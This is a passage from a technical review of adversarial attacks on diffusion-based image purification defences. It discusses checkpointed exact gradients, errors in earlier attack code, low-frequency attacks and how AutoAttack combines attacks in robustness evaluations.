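The purifier produces one image at each noise level while adding noise and another while removing it. The extra term, the deviated-reconstruction loss, measures the distance $d$ between the two images at level $t$. Raising this loss pushes the denoising process off course. The constant $\lambda$ sets the term's overall weight, and $\omega_t$ sets its weight at each level.

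Kang and colleagues prove a bound that links this kind of deviation to errors in the diffusion model's estimate of what natural images look like. The bound gives a reason to expect bad reconstructions, but the classifier won't always mislabel them. For example, it could still recognise a dog that the purifier restored with the wrong fur.

Their attack reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 46.88%, compared with 70.64% for the adjoint attack by Nie and colleagues. On a discrete diffusion purifier, accuracy was 54.69%, compared with 75.00% under BPDA. These results don't show what checkpointing contributed, because the attack on the discrete purifier changed both the gradient and the loss. Kassis and colleagues and Du and colleagues both say that the attack on DiffPure still used the adjoint method, so the improvement there must have come from something other than exact gradients.

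The published drop in accuracy under DiffAttack may have come partly from how the attack counted successes. Du and colleagues ran DiffAttack on their own 510 images and classified each final image by averaging over 50 purifications. Accuracy was 61.57% for DiffPure and 67.65% for the discrete purifier, well above the published figures.

Kassis and colleagues then gave DiffAttack corrected exact gradients and compared it with the plain attack, which uses only the classifier's loss. They used 256 images from each dataset. The table shows worst-of-N robustness and accuracy under majority vote, with ten runs per image on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet.

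| Defence | Plain attack, worst-of-N | DiffAttack, worst-of-N | Plain attack, majority vote | DiffAttack, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | 17.19% | 15.63% | 39.45% | 39.45% |
| GDMP, CIFAR-10 | 7.03% | 3.91% | 16.8% | 14.45% |
| DiffPure, ImageNet | 21.09% | 25% | 32.81% | 42.21% |

With uncorrected gradients, DiffAttack left worst-of-ten robustness on CIFAR-10 at 33.79% for DiffPure and 37.7% for GDMP in the *DiffHammer* paper's tests. Correcting the gradients lowered robustness by 18 and 34 points respectively, while the extra loss changed it by three points or less. Under majority vote, DiffAttack led by six images on GDMP. It trailed by 24 images on ImageNet, about 2.2 standard errors if the two results were independent.

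The extra loss may have helped earlier attacks by making up for a poor gradient. When a loss is placed near the start of denoising, its gradient passes through fewer steps to reach the input, and so through fewer faulty Jacobians. The plain attack applies its loss only at the end of denoising, so its success is also evidence against vanishing gradients being the main obstacle, at least for these two purifiers.

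### Errors in the checkpointing code

Checkpointing gives the exact gradient only if each recomputed step matches the original and the software differentiates through every path from the input to the loss. Kassis and colleagues found four ways earlier code failed to do this.

**Mismatched time steps.** The denoising network takes the current time as an input. The solver library torchsde stores that time as a PyTorch tensor, while checkpointing code may store it as an ordinary number. The two formats round differently, so the recomputed steps run at slightly different times from the originals and have slightly different Jacobians. These errors accumulate as the attacker multiplies the Jacobians.

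Kassis and colleagues compared a wrong gradient with the correct one on one CIFAR-10 image. They divided the length of the difference between the two by the length of the correct gradient. This relative error exceeded 90% from a noise time of 0.03 and reached 100% at 0.1, DiffPure's usual setting. These figures don't support their conclusion that the two gradients were nearly at right angles, because gradients of equal length at right angles would give an error of 141%. An error of 100% could mean that gradients of equal length were 60 degrees apart, or that the wrong gradient had shrunk almost to zero. The error is large, but its size doesn't show how many of the gradient's components had the wrong sign, which matters more for PGD.

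If the recomputed step draws new noise, it produces a different image from the original step. In DiffPure this is harmless when the code has saved every image, because the added noise doesn't affect the step's Jacobian. It matters if the code saves only every tenth image, for example, because the images in between come out differently. It also matters if the purifier uses random numbers elsewhere in the step, as some guided purifiers do. A related error arises when the GPU software picks a different algorithm for the same operation during recomputation. On DiffPure this changed the gradient by less than 0.01%, enough to flip the signs only of entries very close to zero.

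**Missing guidance gradients.** A guided purifier such as GDMP pulls the image back towards the input at every step. In simplified form, with $m_t$ for the unguided step and $\gamma_t$ for the strength of the pull,

$$x_{t-1} = m_t(x_t) - \gamma_t\,(x_t - x)$$

The input $x$ now affects the result in two ways. It determines the noisy image at the start, and it enters again at every step through the guidance. The exact gradient has to include both:

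$$\nabla_x L = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_K}\; a_K + \sum_{t=1}^{K} \gamma_t\, a_{t-1}$$

Basic checkpointing leaves out the sum. GDMP also computes its pull as a gradient, which software treats as a constant by default when it differentiates the step, so the Jacobian inside $a_K$ is wrong too.

Leaving the guidance out of the gradient calculation can make the gradient far too large. Suppose each unguided step multiplies a small change by 1.2 and $\gamma_t = 0.4$. With guidance, each step multiplies the current change by 0.8 and adds 0.4 times the change made to the original input. After 36 steps the change has doubled. Code that treats the guidance as fixed would multiply by 1.2 at every step and compute a factor of about 700. The gradient's signs can also be wrong, because an image has thousands of colour values, each growing at its own rate. On one image with 36 GDMP steps, Kassis and colleagues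 measured an error more than 10,000 times the length of the correct gradient.

The purifier MimicDiffusion generates an image from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, so an attacker who omits the guidance gradients has no useful gradient. Its reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.67%. With the guidance gradients included, Kassis and colleagues measured 25.78% under a majority vote of 128 runs.

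The *DiffHammer* code computed the wrong gradient because it used a surrogate only on the backward pass. It ran the full purifier forward and saved its images, then differentiated longer steps that started from those images but had not produced them. With the paper's settings of ten steps forward and five backward, the error's norm was about as large as the correct gradient's.

Evaluators can catch some of these mistakes by comparing each recomputed image with the saved one, as Kassis and colleagues did. That check would reveal a wrong time or wrong noise but not a missing guidance gradient, because the images are still correct when the software doesn't differentiate part of the step. Du and colleagues compared the gradients themselves with those from ordinary backpropagation, and they agreed to about one part in a million.

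### How much the corrections changed

Kassis and colleagues repeated earlier attacks on CIFAR-10 with corrected gradients, classifying the final image after a single purification. DiffPure's accuracy was 48.05%, compared with 62.11% in an evaluation by Liu and colleagues that also used checkpointing.

This test doesn't isolate the effect of the corrections, because the new attack averaged 128 random runs per step, while earlier attacks typically averaged 10 to 20. Less noise could account for some of the 14-point drop. A more convincing test averaged only ten runs per step and used Liu and colleagues' stricter rule, which counts an image as robust only if all 20 final purifications give the right class. Accuracy fell from 56.25% to 30.86% on DiffPure and from 40.97% to 10.55% on GDMP.

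Missing guidance gradients would explain much of the drop on GDMP. DiffPure has no guidance, and failing to reproduce the noise doesn't affect its gradient if the code saves every image, so mismatched time steps are the most likely cause of the drop on DiffPure. Kassis and colleagues say only that earlier attacks probably used the solver library with the timing problem.

### Exact gradients against BPDA and the adjoint method

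Du and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison between the exact gradient and BPDA. They attacked the same 510 CIFAR-10 images with each, using 100 steps and 20 runs per step. The table shows accuracy when the defence averages 50 purifications. The limits are 8/255 for $\ell_\infty$ and 0.5 for $\ell_2$.

| Purifier | BPDA, $\ell_\infty$ | Exact, $\ell_\infty$ | BPDA, $\ell_2$ | Exact, $\ell_2$ |
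|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-based diffusion (DiffPure) | 86.08% | 41.76% | 89.80% | 77.65% |
| Discrete diffusion | 76.47% | 35.48% | 85.10% | 68.23% |
| Energy-based | 49.80% | 6.08% | 73.13% | 41.76% |

Under the $\ell_\infty$ limit, exact gradients lowered accuracy by 41 to 44 points more than BPDA did. Sampling error is about two points for each figure, too small to explain these gaps.

The adjoint method was also a much weaker attack than exact gradients. On 100 ImageNet images, exact gradients reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 22% with one classifier and 34% with another, compared with 40.93% and 44.39% in Nie and colleagues' original adjoint tests. With so few images, the standard errors are four to five points, so the gap of about 19 points for the first classifier is stronger evidence than the gap of about 10 for the second.

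Du and colleagues also reran the adjoint attack on 100 CIFAR-10 images. It left accuracy at 91.67%, barely below the 93.33% on clean images. Nie and colleagues, and later Lee and Kim, had lowered accuracy to 70% to 75% with the same method. The rerun was therefore unusually weak, and the older figures give a fairer idea of the gap.

### When an exact gradient is useless

The energy-based result needs a qualification. Du and colleagues didn't obtain the 6.08% on the original purifier but on a version they had retrained. Each step of this kind of purifier moves the image in the direction that lowers an energy $U$, which a network computes. The step and its Jacobian are

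$$x' = x - \frac{\eta^2}{2}\nabla U(x) + \eta z, \qquad J = I - \frac{\eta^2}{2}\nabla^2 U(x)$$

The original network uses Leaky ReLU, which consists of two straight lines joined at zero. This makes the network piecewise linear, so its second derivative $\nabla^2 U$ is zero almost everywhere. The exact Jacobian of every step is then the identity matrix, and the exact gradient is the same as the gradient from BPDA with the identity.

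The purifier's output still changes whenever the image moves from one flat piece to another. The exact derivative misses this because it describes only the piece the image is currently on. Rounding causes the same problem.

Du and colleagues therefore trained a version with a smooth activation function, which has a useful second derivative. The like-for-like comparison is on that version, where accuracy falls from 49.80% to 6.08%. In their re-evaluation, the original keeps 53.5%, close to the 54.90% its designers reported. The two versions are built the same way and have similar accuracy under BPDA, so the original's true robust accuracy is probably far below 53.5%. An attacker could check this by making adversarial images on the smooth version and testing them on the original.

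### Exact gradients against the surrogate

Du and colleagues call exact gradients "essential for reliable benchmarking". That is a fair criticism of BPDA and the adjoint method, but the surrogate process gives results much closer to those from exact gradients. The table lists the comparisons on CIFAR-10.

| Comparison | Images in exact test | Surrogate | Exact | Source of surrogate result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
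| *ADBM*, DiffPure | 512, three trials | 51.13% | 45.83% | Lee and Kim |
| Du and colleagues, DiffPure, average of 50 runs | 510 | 50.59% | 41.76% | Du and colleagues |
| Kassis and colleagues, DiffPure, single run | 256 | 48.28% | 48.05% | Lee and Kim |
| Kassis and colleagues, DiffPure, majority of ten | 256 | 43.75% | 39.45% | Kassis and colleagues |
| Kassis and colleagues, GDMP, single run | 256 | 24.53% | 19.53% | Lee and Kim |

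The exact gradient did better in all five comparisons, by 0.2 to 8.8 points. But three of them use Lee and Kim's results, so those three gaps also reflect differences in images and attack settings.

Kassis and colleagues say that their majority-vote result "unequivocally" proves the advantage of exact gradients, but the gap is 4.3 points, or 11 of 256 images. An accuracy of 40% measured on 256 images has a standard error of about three points, and the difference between two such accuracies has a standard error of more than four if the samples are independent. If both attacks used the same images, the comparison is more precise than this calculation suggests, but judging it requires the number of images that each attack broke and the other did not.

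The 8.8-point gap that Du and colleagues found is the strongest evidence for the exact gradient, since both attacks used the same 510 images. The gap would be nearly three standard errors even if the two attacks had used independent samples. However, accuracy on clean images was 87.06% in the surrogate test and 93.33% in the exact one, which they attribute to the surrogate's denoising steps. The surrogate attack may therefore have been tested on a somewhat different purifier. If that purifier was easier to attack, the true gap is larger than 8.8 points.

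An attack with exact gradients can also do worse than one with surrogate gradients if the rest of the attack is weak. *ADBM* reports that an earlier checkpointing attack by Chen and colleagues left DiffPure with 53.52% robust accuracy, compared with 51.13% under Lee and Kim's surrogate attack. It attributes the weaker result to too few attack steps or random runs. *ADBM* found no gain from doubling its own 200 steps or 20 runs. Liu and colleagues' attack, whose gradients were exact in principle, left robust accuracy at 62.11%, about 14 points higher than the surrogate attack did on the same kind of classifier.

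*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) shows that the number of attack steps still matters when the gradient is exact. It tests purifiers on web pages that AI agents act on. The attack uses checkpointing to compute gradients through every run of the denoising network, and BPDA only for JPEG compression. On 20 pages, extending the attack to 180 steps and adding a restart lowered one purifier's accuracy by 2.5 points and another's by 15. The sample is tiny, and the interval for the second figure runs from 2.5 to 30 points, but the original attack probably stopped too early on that purifier.

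### When the surrogate is enough

A surrogate is enough to refute a claim of robustness, for example if a designer reports 70% accuracy under attack and a surrogate attack reduces it to 47% on the real defence. A surrogate is also useful for trying out many versions of a purifier during development, when large differences matter most.

A surrogate gradient is less suitable for supporting a claim or ranking similar defences. The purifier proposed in *ADBM* was on average 4.4 points more robust than DiffPure, which is about the same as the gap between surrogate and exact gradients in several of the comparisons. A surrogate that suits one purifier better than the other could therefore reverse their ranking. A surrogate for a guided purifier also needs the guidance gradients, because shortening the purification process doesn't restore them.

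Checkpointing removes memory as a reason to prefer a surrogate. It holds one denoising step in memory, while a 20-step surrogate with ordinary backpropagation holds 20. Kassis and colleagues argue that the surrogate's speed gives attackers little practical advantage, since they can prepare adversarial images in advance. Speed matters more to evaluators, who must repeat the attack on hundreds of images for every defence they test.

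The surrogate takes four minutes per image instead of 18, so an evaluator who has time to attack 510 images with exact gradients could attack about 2,300 with the surrogate. For an accuracy near 40%, the larger sample would reduce the standard error from 2.2 points to 1.0. But if the surrogate overstates robustness by four points or more, as most of the comparisons suggest, the smaller test with exact gradients would still give the more accurate figure.

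## Which adversarial examples do defence-aware attacks add?

The defended model and the distance limit determine which images are adversarial, so a more accurate gradient does not create new ones. It lets the attack find some that it would miss with an approximate gradient.

### Existing examples, found examples and purified outputs

For a given input, the adversarial examples are all the images within the distance limit that the defended model misclassifies. If the defence is randomised, the evaluator also has to choose how often the model must misclassify an image for it to count, for example in more than half of its runs.

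An attack usually returns one image per input, so it finds only a tiny part of this set. The adversarial distribution is the spread of the examples that one or more attacks find. The purifier turns each of these examples into another image, which the attacker influences but doesn't choose directly, and which may lie far outside the distance limit. Kassis and colleagues also use "adversarial distribution" for these outputs, so the phrase can refer to the images entering the purifier or to those leaving it.

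The filter that replaces two pixels with their average shows how an attack can miss existing adversarial examples. Suppose the attacker can move each pixel by up to eight levels, and the classifier makes a mistake once the average rises by more than four levels. One eighth of all permitted changes are adversarial. BPDA with the identity finds none of them because it never changes the average, while an attack using the full gradient succeeds.

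Kassis and colleagues ran BPDA and exact-gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 and scored them by majority vote over ten purifications. DiffPure's accuracy was 72.27% under BPDA and 39.45% under exact gradients. If both attacks used the same 256 images, the exact-gradient attack broke at least 84 that BPDA did not. GDMP's accuracy was 53.52% under BPDA and 16.8% under exact gradients, which on the same assumption gives at least 94 such images. The true counts could be higher, because BPDA may have broken some images that the exact-gradient attack missed.

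### How an attack steers the purifier

The usual argument for diffusion purification is that it returns a natural-looking image whatever it receives. Kassis and colleagues cite an earlier result for the probability of an output $\hat x$ given an input $x$:

$$\Pr(\hat x \mid x) \;\propto\; p(\hat x)\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{\bar\alpha\,\|\hat x - x\|_2^2}{2(1-\bar\alpha)}\right)$$

Here $p$ is the distribution of natural images. The first factor makes unnatural outputs rare, and the second favours outputs close to the input. If the denoising network has learned $p$ perfectly, as the formula assumes, the purifier should almost never return an image with an adversarial pattern, because such an image is not natural. But a real network makes errors, and an attacker can look for inputs that exploit them.

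Theorem 3.1 in *DiffBreak* concerns an attack that averages exact gradients over many random runs. It states that such an attack optimises the whole denoising process, pushing the purifier towards outputs that the classifier gets wrong. The proof has four steps:

1. Let $q(\hat x)$ be the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong classes for output $\hat x$. Let $p(\tau \mid x)$ be the probability density of a complete denoising path $\tau$, which ends at the image $\hat x_\tau$. The attacker wants to raise $Q(x) = \int q(\hat x_\tau)\, p(\tau \mid x)\, d\tau$.
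2. For a fixed path, $q$ doesn't depend on the input. The gradient is therefore $\nabla_x Q = \int q(\hat x_\tau)\, \nabla_x p(\tau \mid x)\, d\tau$. A small change to the input raises $Q$ only by making paths that end in misclassified images more likely.
3. Path densities are hard to compute, so the proof rewrites the same quantity using the purifier's noise $\xi$, whose distribution doesn't depend on the input. If $g_\xi$ is the purifier with that noise, then $\nabla_x Q = \mathbb{E}_\xi\big[\nabla_x\, q(g_\xi(x))\big]$.
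4. Averaging over many runs estimates this expectation.

The last two steps describe EOT with full gradients. In their conference slides, Kassis and colleagues summarise the result as an equivalence between attacking the classifier through the purifier and steering the purifier. The attacker changes the images that the denoising network receives at each step. The network's parameters stay fixed, although the theorem describes the attack as modifying them.

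Suppose a purifier receives a picture of a cat and returns a clean cat in 90% of runs and a clean dog in 10%. The classifier labels both outputs correctly, so the defended model is wrong 10% of the time. A perturbation that raises the share of dogs to 60% makes the defended model wrong 60% of the time, although the classifier still makes no mistakes. For the defended model to be robust, the purifier therefore has to return an image of the right class, not just a natural image.

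### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem assumes that the process is smooth, but it includes no distance limit and no bound on how far an attacker can shift the outputs. It therefore holds even for a purifier that barely responds to its input. For such a purifier, the gradient would point in the right direction, but following it as far as an attack's distance limit allows would barely change the outputs.

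The proof also uses nothing specific to diffusion. It applies equally to a defence that only adds random noise to the image, where "steering the defence" just means moving the centre of the noise. Kassis and colleagues conclude that the attack targets the denoising network rather than the classifier, but that conclusion depends on how one writes the gradient. The classifier's own gradient appears in step 3 but not in step 2, even though the two expressions are equal.

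The theorem also doesn't prove that the outputs stop looking natural, since both outputs in the cat and dog example are natural images. Whether the network's outputs leave the natural distribution depends on its errors, which the proof doesn't measure.

Suppose a cat and a dog are equally probable as natural images, and the attack starts from the cat. By the formula for a perfect network, the purifier favours the dog only if the attacked image is closer to the dog than to the cat. If every colour value differs by the same amount between the two, an attacker who can change each value by at most eight levels can achieve this only when the difference is below 16 levels. Few photographs of cats have a natural dog that close, so a perfect purifier should rarely turn one into the other under attack. The success of exact-gradient attacks therefore points to errors in the trained network, or to natural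 images that the classifier gets wrong.

### How far the purified image moves

In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) ran PGD on CIFAR-10 images with a limit of 8/255, then purified the results with DDPM. Purification moved the images further from the clean originals, increasing the average $\ell_2$ distance from 1.08 to 3.64.

As a group, however, the purified images resembled clean images more than the attacked images did. Liu and Wei measured this with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the overall statistics of two sets of images. The result counts against a strong reading of Theorem 3.1, in which the outputs leave the natural distribution altogether. But the distance is a coarse measure, and Liu and Wei found that it didn't consistently track robustness across purifiers.

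The purifier's own noise produced about 170 times as much variance in the output as changing the input within a small neighbourhood did. When Liu and Wei fixed the noise, the purifier shrank a cloud of randomly perturbed inputs from a radius of 1.00 to 0.24, but when the noise varied, the cloud grew to 3.28. An attacker can do better than a random perturbation by choosing directions that the purifier shrinks least, but still has limited influence over the output.

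When the noise was fixed and the attacker knew it, PGD reduced accuracy from 85.8% to 23.7%. When Liu and Wei made perturbations for one fixed draw of noise and tested them on another, accuracy was 77.4%. The average cosine between perturbations made for different draws was only 0.08. Most images therefore have an adversarial example for any particular run, but examples that work across many runs are harder to find and may be much rarer.

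Liu and Wei treat the 23.7% as the purifier's true robustness and attribute the rest to gradient masking. This conclusion seems too strong for an attacker who can't predict the noise, because a perturbation that works on most runs may not exist for every image. Their fixed-noise tests give the sense of scale that Theorem 3.1 lacks. With 50 noising steps, the purifier shrank small random changes to about 30% of their size and kept 8.6% accuracy. With 150 steps, it shrank them to 20% and kept 35.3% accuracy.

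### Borrowing from transfer attacks

An attacker can also favour perturbations that work under many conditions. Researchers developed such methods to fool models they had no access to, but the methods also suit random purifiers, because each draw of noise gives a slightly different model.

One method, input diversity, randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) tested it on undefended ImageNet classifiers. Examples made on one network fooled a second network 53.8% of the time, compared with 20.8% without the random changes. They still fooled the original network about 99% of the time.

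Translation smoothing favours perturbations that still work when the image shifts by a few pixels. The attacker blurs a single gradient, which approximates the average gradient over the shifted copies without computing each one. If three neighbouring gradient entries are 3, −1 and 2, their average is positive, so the attack raises the middle pixel along with the others. The resulting loss is slightly lower on the current run, but the smoother perturbation may also work on other runs.

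Wang and colleagues' *DiffHammer* paper includes both methods and the two variance-reducing attacks, VMI and SVRE, in its CIFAR-10 tests at 8/255. Each cell gives average robustness, then worst-of-ten robustness.

| Attack | DiffPure | GDMP | LM |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 52.73% / 31.05% | 49.41% / 36.91% | 17.99% / 9.38% |
| Input diversity | 45.64% / 25.20% | 43.40% / 32.42% | 38.81% / 23.83% |
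| Translation smoothing | 45.04% / 25.20% | 45.43% / 34.77% | 41.13% / 25.59% |
| VMI | 50.55% / 28.71% | 50.76% / 37.11% | 21.97% / 11.72% |
| SVRE | 59.12% / 32.81% | 60.37% / 42.77% | 36.11% / 19.53% |

On DiffPure and GDMP, input diversity and translation smoothing lowered average robustness by four to eight points more than PGD did. On LM, they were weaker than PGD by more than 20 points. PGD already worked well on LM, so the two techniques may have discarded useful detail in the gradient.

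Wang and colleagues ran these tests with the faulty gradients that Kassis and colleagues later corrected. With corrected gradients, the plain attack reduced worst-of-ten robustness on DiffPure and GDMP below every figure in those two columns. Smoothing and input diversity may therefore have compensated for the faulty gradients. The results also don't list which images each attack succeeded on, so we can't confirm that the two methods found examples that PGD would always miss.

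### The low-frequency attack

Blurring a gradient favours low-frequency perturbations, which change gradually across an image and should survive a purifier's noise better than fine patterns do. For example, noise with a standard deviation of 40 brightness levels at each pixel easily hides an eight-level change to one pixel. But if the attacker makes the same change across a 16-by-16-pixel block, the noise in the block's average has a standard deviation of only 2.5 levels, so the change stands out.

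Kassis and colleagues designed an attack around this idea by adapting a method for removing watermarks from images. It passes the image through a chain of filters, each of which replaces every pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The attack learns separate weights for each pixel, along with a direct change to the image. Another set of weights limits blending across edges, where blurring would be most visible.

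The attack has no pixel limit. It uses LPIPS, a measure of visual difference based on the internal features of a neural network, and minimises

$$\ell(x') + c\,\max\{\mathrm{LPIPS}(x, x') - 0.05,\; 0\}$$

where $\ell$ is low when the defended model misclassifies $x'$ and $c$ is a large constant. The second term is zero while the visual difference is at most 0.05, and the attack discards any result above that threshold.

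The table compares this attack with AutoAttack under the usual pixel limits, with exact gradients for both. The figures show accuracy under majority vote, over 128 runs on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet.

| Defence | Classifier | AutoAttack | Low-frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-70-16 | 47.72% | 3.13% |
| GDMP, CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-70-16 | 32.81% | 0.39% |
| DiffPure, ImageNet | WideResNet-50-2 | 29.69% | 0% |
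| DiffPure, ImageNet | DeiT-S | 32.81% | 0% |
| GDMP, ImageNet | DeiT-S | 32.83% | 0.39% |

Kassis and colleagues tested ten combinations of purifier and classifier, and accuracy was at most 3.13% in all of them. Putting an adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure didn't help, as its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0.78%. The attack also succeeded on some images that AutoAttack had failed to break.

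Replacing the pixel limit with a perceptual one widens the threat model as well as the search, because the attack can then use images that the pixel limit would have ruled out. These results therefore don't show that the purifiers have almost no robustness at 8/255. Running the filter attack with the pixel limit added would separate the two effects, but Kassis and colleagues don't report such a test.

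A comparison in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* suggests that the wider limit may account for part of the success. Wang and colleagues set the LPIPS limit for the *DiffBreak* attack at 0.0258, the visual difference their own PGD attack produced at 4/255. Under that limit, the *DiffBreak* attack was less effective than theirs. Both attacks used a three-step surrogate and had no access to the target purifier, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about an attack with exact gradients.

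Kassis and colleagues took the threshold of 0.05 from earlier work and consider it a guarantee that people won't notice the changes. A threshold on a learned measure can't guarantee that for every image, although it does exclude obvious damage. They rejected another attack, StAdv, which moves pixels instead of recolouring them, because it visibly distorted ImageNet pictures when it defeated the purifiers.

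### Do different attacks find different examples?

Attacks with the same limit can produce recognisably different perturbations. *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples* (Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues, 2021) showed that one can identify the attack algorithm from an adversarial example. The algorithms also differed in which parts of the image and the network they affected.

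An attack's starting points can affect how widely it searches. *Diversity can be Transferred* (2020) proposes choosing a random direction in the classifier's outputs, changing the image to move the outputs as far as possible in that direction, and starting the attack from there. The average distance between the outputs at different starting points was 6.41, compared with 0.38 for ordinary random starts. The update rule can also affect how widely an attack searches. *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022) tested a rule that combines the current gradient with earlier search directions. Its last ten search points were more spread out than those of AutoAttack's variant of PGD, and it succeeded more often. The greater spread may be one reason, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect.

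More varied examples don't always make a stronger attack. *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (2020) learns, for each input, a probability distribution over perturbations that makes the expected loss high. Over 100 test images, the average $\ell_2$ distance between examples drawn from these distributions was 1.95, compared with 1.56 for PGD, but the two methods had similar attack power. The wider spread is meant to help in training, where the classifier learns to lower its loss over the whole distribution, which should make the loss flatter around each image.

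For an evaluator, it matters more whether one attack succeeds where another fails. *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023) tested models that label every pixel of an image and recorded which attack needed the smallest perturbation for each test image. Overall, this was most often ALMAProx or PDPGD. On two of the models, however, it was an attack from a third family, DAG, for a significant share of images, so leaving DAG out would have overstated those models' robustness.

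None of these studies compares approximate and exact gradients through a diffusion purifier, but they do support choosing attacks that search in different ways, as Tramèr and colleagues recommend. Close variants of PGD are unlikely to give very different results. An attack such as Brendel and Bethge (B&B) searches differently, starting from an image that the model already misclassifies and moving along the decision boundary towards the original image.

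## How are adaptive attacks combined with standard ones?

Evaluators run several attacks on every image and count the image as robust only if all of them fail, a rule called the per-example worst case. They use this rule because an attacker needs only one method that works, so a defender has to show that none does, an asymmetry described by Athalye and colleagues.

### The per-example worst case

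Let $s_a(x)$ be 1 if the model still classifies image $x$ correctly after attack $a$, and 0 if it doesn't. Over $n$ test images, the robust accuracy under a set of attacks is

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} \min_{a}\, s_a(x)$$

Suppose a defended model classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly before any attack. Attack A breaks 400 of them, attack B breaks 350, and both break 250 of the same images. A alone leaves 500 images, or 50% robust accuracy, and B alone leaves 55%. Together they break 400 + 350 − 250 = 500 images, which leaves 400, or 40%. An evaluator who reports only the best single attack overstates robust accuracy by ten points, even though the results already collected are enough to compute the lower figure.

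B breaks 100 images that A missed. It would have added nothing if A had already broken all of B's images, and robust accuracy would have dropped to 15% if the two sets hadn't overlapped at all. An attack with a poor score by itself can therefore still be worth running. A third attack that breaks only 60 images leaves robust accuracy at 84% when run alone, but if 50 of those images had survived both A and B, it lowers the combined figure from 40% to 35%. Evaluators can only see this if they record the result for each image as well as the totals.

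Croce and Hein (2020) compare four attacks, used individually and together, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. On one CIFAR-10 classifier, the best single attack reduced robust accuracy to 29.10% and the four together reduced it to 26.93%, a difference of 217 images out of 10,000. This was the largest difference among the 46 models in their main results. For 30 of the 46, combining the attacks lowered robust accuracy by less than 0.1 points compared with the best single attack.

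The larger benefit of combining attacks is that the evaluation doesn't depend on any single one. An attack that works on most models may fail badly on a particular model, and the evaluator seldom knows in advance which attack will fail.

### AutoAttack's four parts

The four attacks make up AutoAttack, which has become the usual attack baseline for classifiers without randomness. Its settings are fixed, so evaluators don't have to tune it for each defence. The last column of the table shows each attack's largest gap, in points of robust accuracy, from the best of the four on the same model.

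| Part | How it searches | Largest gap to the best part |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy loss | One run of 100 gradient steps | 89 points |
| APGD, targeted DLR loss | Nine runs of 100 steps, each towards a different wrong class | 12 points |
| FAB | Nine runs of 100 steps, looking for the smallest change that works | 59 points |
| Square Attack | One run of 5,000 queries, without gradients | 70 points |

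APGD is PGD with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of twice the perturbation limit so it can cross the allowed region quickly. In a 100-step run, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, it halves the step size and returns to the best image found so far. It does the same if neither the best loss nor the step size has changed since the last check. With cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of six hand-tuned versions of PGD on 32 of 43 models.

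The second part replaces the loss. Cross-entropy has a weakness that a defence can exploit, even by accident. Suppose a classifier gives three classes scores of 10, 6 and 2. Multiplying all the scores by 100 changes none of its decisions, but the probability of a wrong class falls to about $e^{-400}$, which a computer working at standard precision rounds to zero. The gradient becomes zero as well, and PGD has nothing to follow. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss avoids this by dividing one gap between scores by another:

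$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{m - z_y}{h_1 - h_3}$$

Here $z_y$ is the score of the correct class, $m$ is the highest score of any other class, and $h_1$ and $h_3$ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. In the example, the multiplication leaves the loss unchanged at −4/8 = −0.5. The targeted version aims at one chosen wrong class at a time. On one CIFAR-10 model, APGD with cross-entropy left accuracy at 89.48%, while the targeted DLR loss reduced it to 0%.

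FAB uses gradients to look for the nearest point at which the model changes its answer, rather than the highest loss within the limit. Square Attack works without gradients by trying random changes and keeping those that help. It was useful against k-Winners-Take-All, the defence whose output jumps when the input changes slightly. FAB broke no images there, and targeted DLR left 32.34% of images correctly classified, compared with 20.44% for Square Attack and 18.50% for the combination.

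Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers reported for all but one model, where it was 0.03 percentage points higher. It was more than ten points lower for 13 models and more than 30 points lower for eight.

### Running the cheapest attack first

To find the worst case, evaluators can start with the attack that needs the least compute, then run each later attack only on the images that are still unbroken. Once one attack has broken an image, the others can't change that image's result, at least when the defence is deterministic.

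Suppose attack A takes one minute per image and an attack with exact gradients takes 13. Running the exact attack on all 900 correctly classified images takes 11,700 minutes. If A runs first, it takes 900 minutes and breaks 400 images, so the exact attack runs only on the remaining 500, which takes 6,500 minutes. The total is 7,400 minutes, and the result is the same as if both attacks had run on all 900.

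Running the first attack saves time overall if it breaks more than one image in 13. On a diffusion purifier, Du and colleagues measured four minutes for a surrogate and 18 for exact gradients, so there the first attack has to break more than 22% of the images. Surrogates usually exceed that rate easily.

This shortcut doesn't show whether the exact attack would have broken the 400 images that A had already broken, so the results can't be used to compare the two attacks. Measuring how much better exact gradients are requires running both attacks on every image.

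AutoAttack runs its attacks in sequence, so its running time depends on the model. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) report in *Adversarial Frontiers* that AutoAttack needed 192 queries per image on a model with no robustness to the attack and 6,691 on one with 67.8% robust accuracy, counting each forward or backward pass as one query.

Most of that time goes on images that no attack will break. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reduces it in two ways. Its attack restarts PGD several times and uses the early restarts to choose where later ones begin. For each image, the first restart picks a random direction in the classifier's outputs, changes the image to shift the outputs in that direction, and runs PGD from there. The attack records the directions that led to success. Later restarts favour directions that have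 the same signs as the recorded ones for the correct class and for one other class chosen at random.

The useful directions differed between models. On some models, successful attacks tended to start by raising the score of the correct class, which seems backwards. Liu and colleagues suspect gradient masking in those models.

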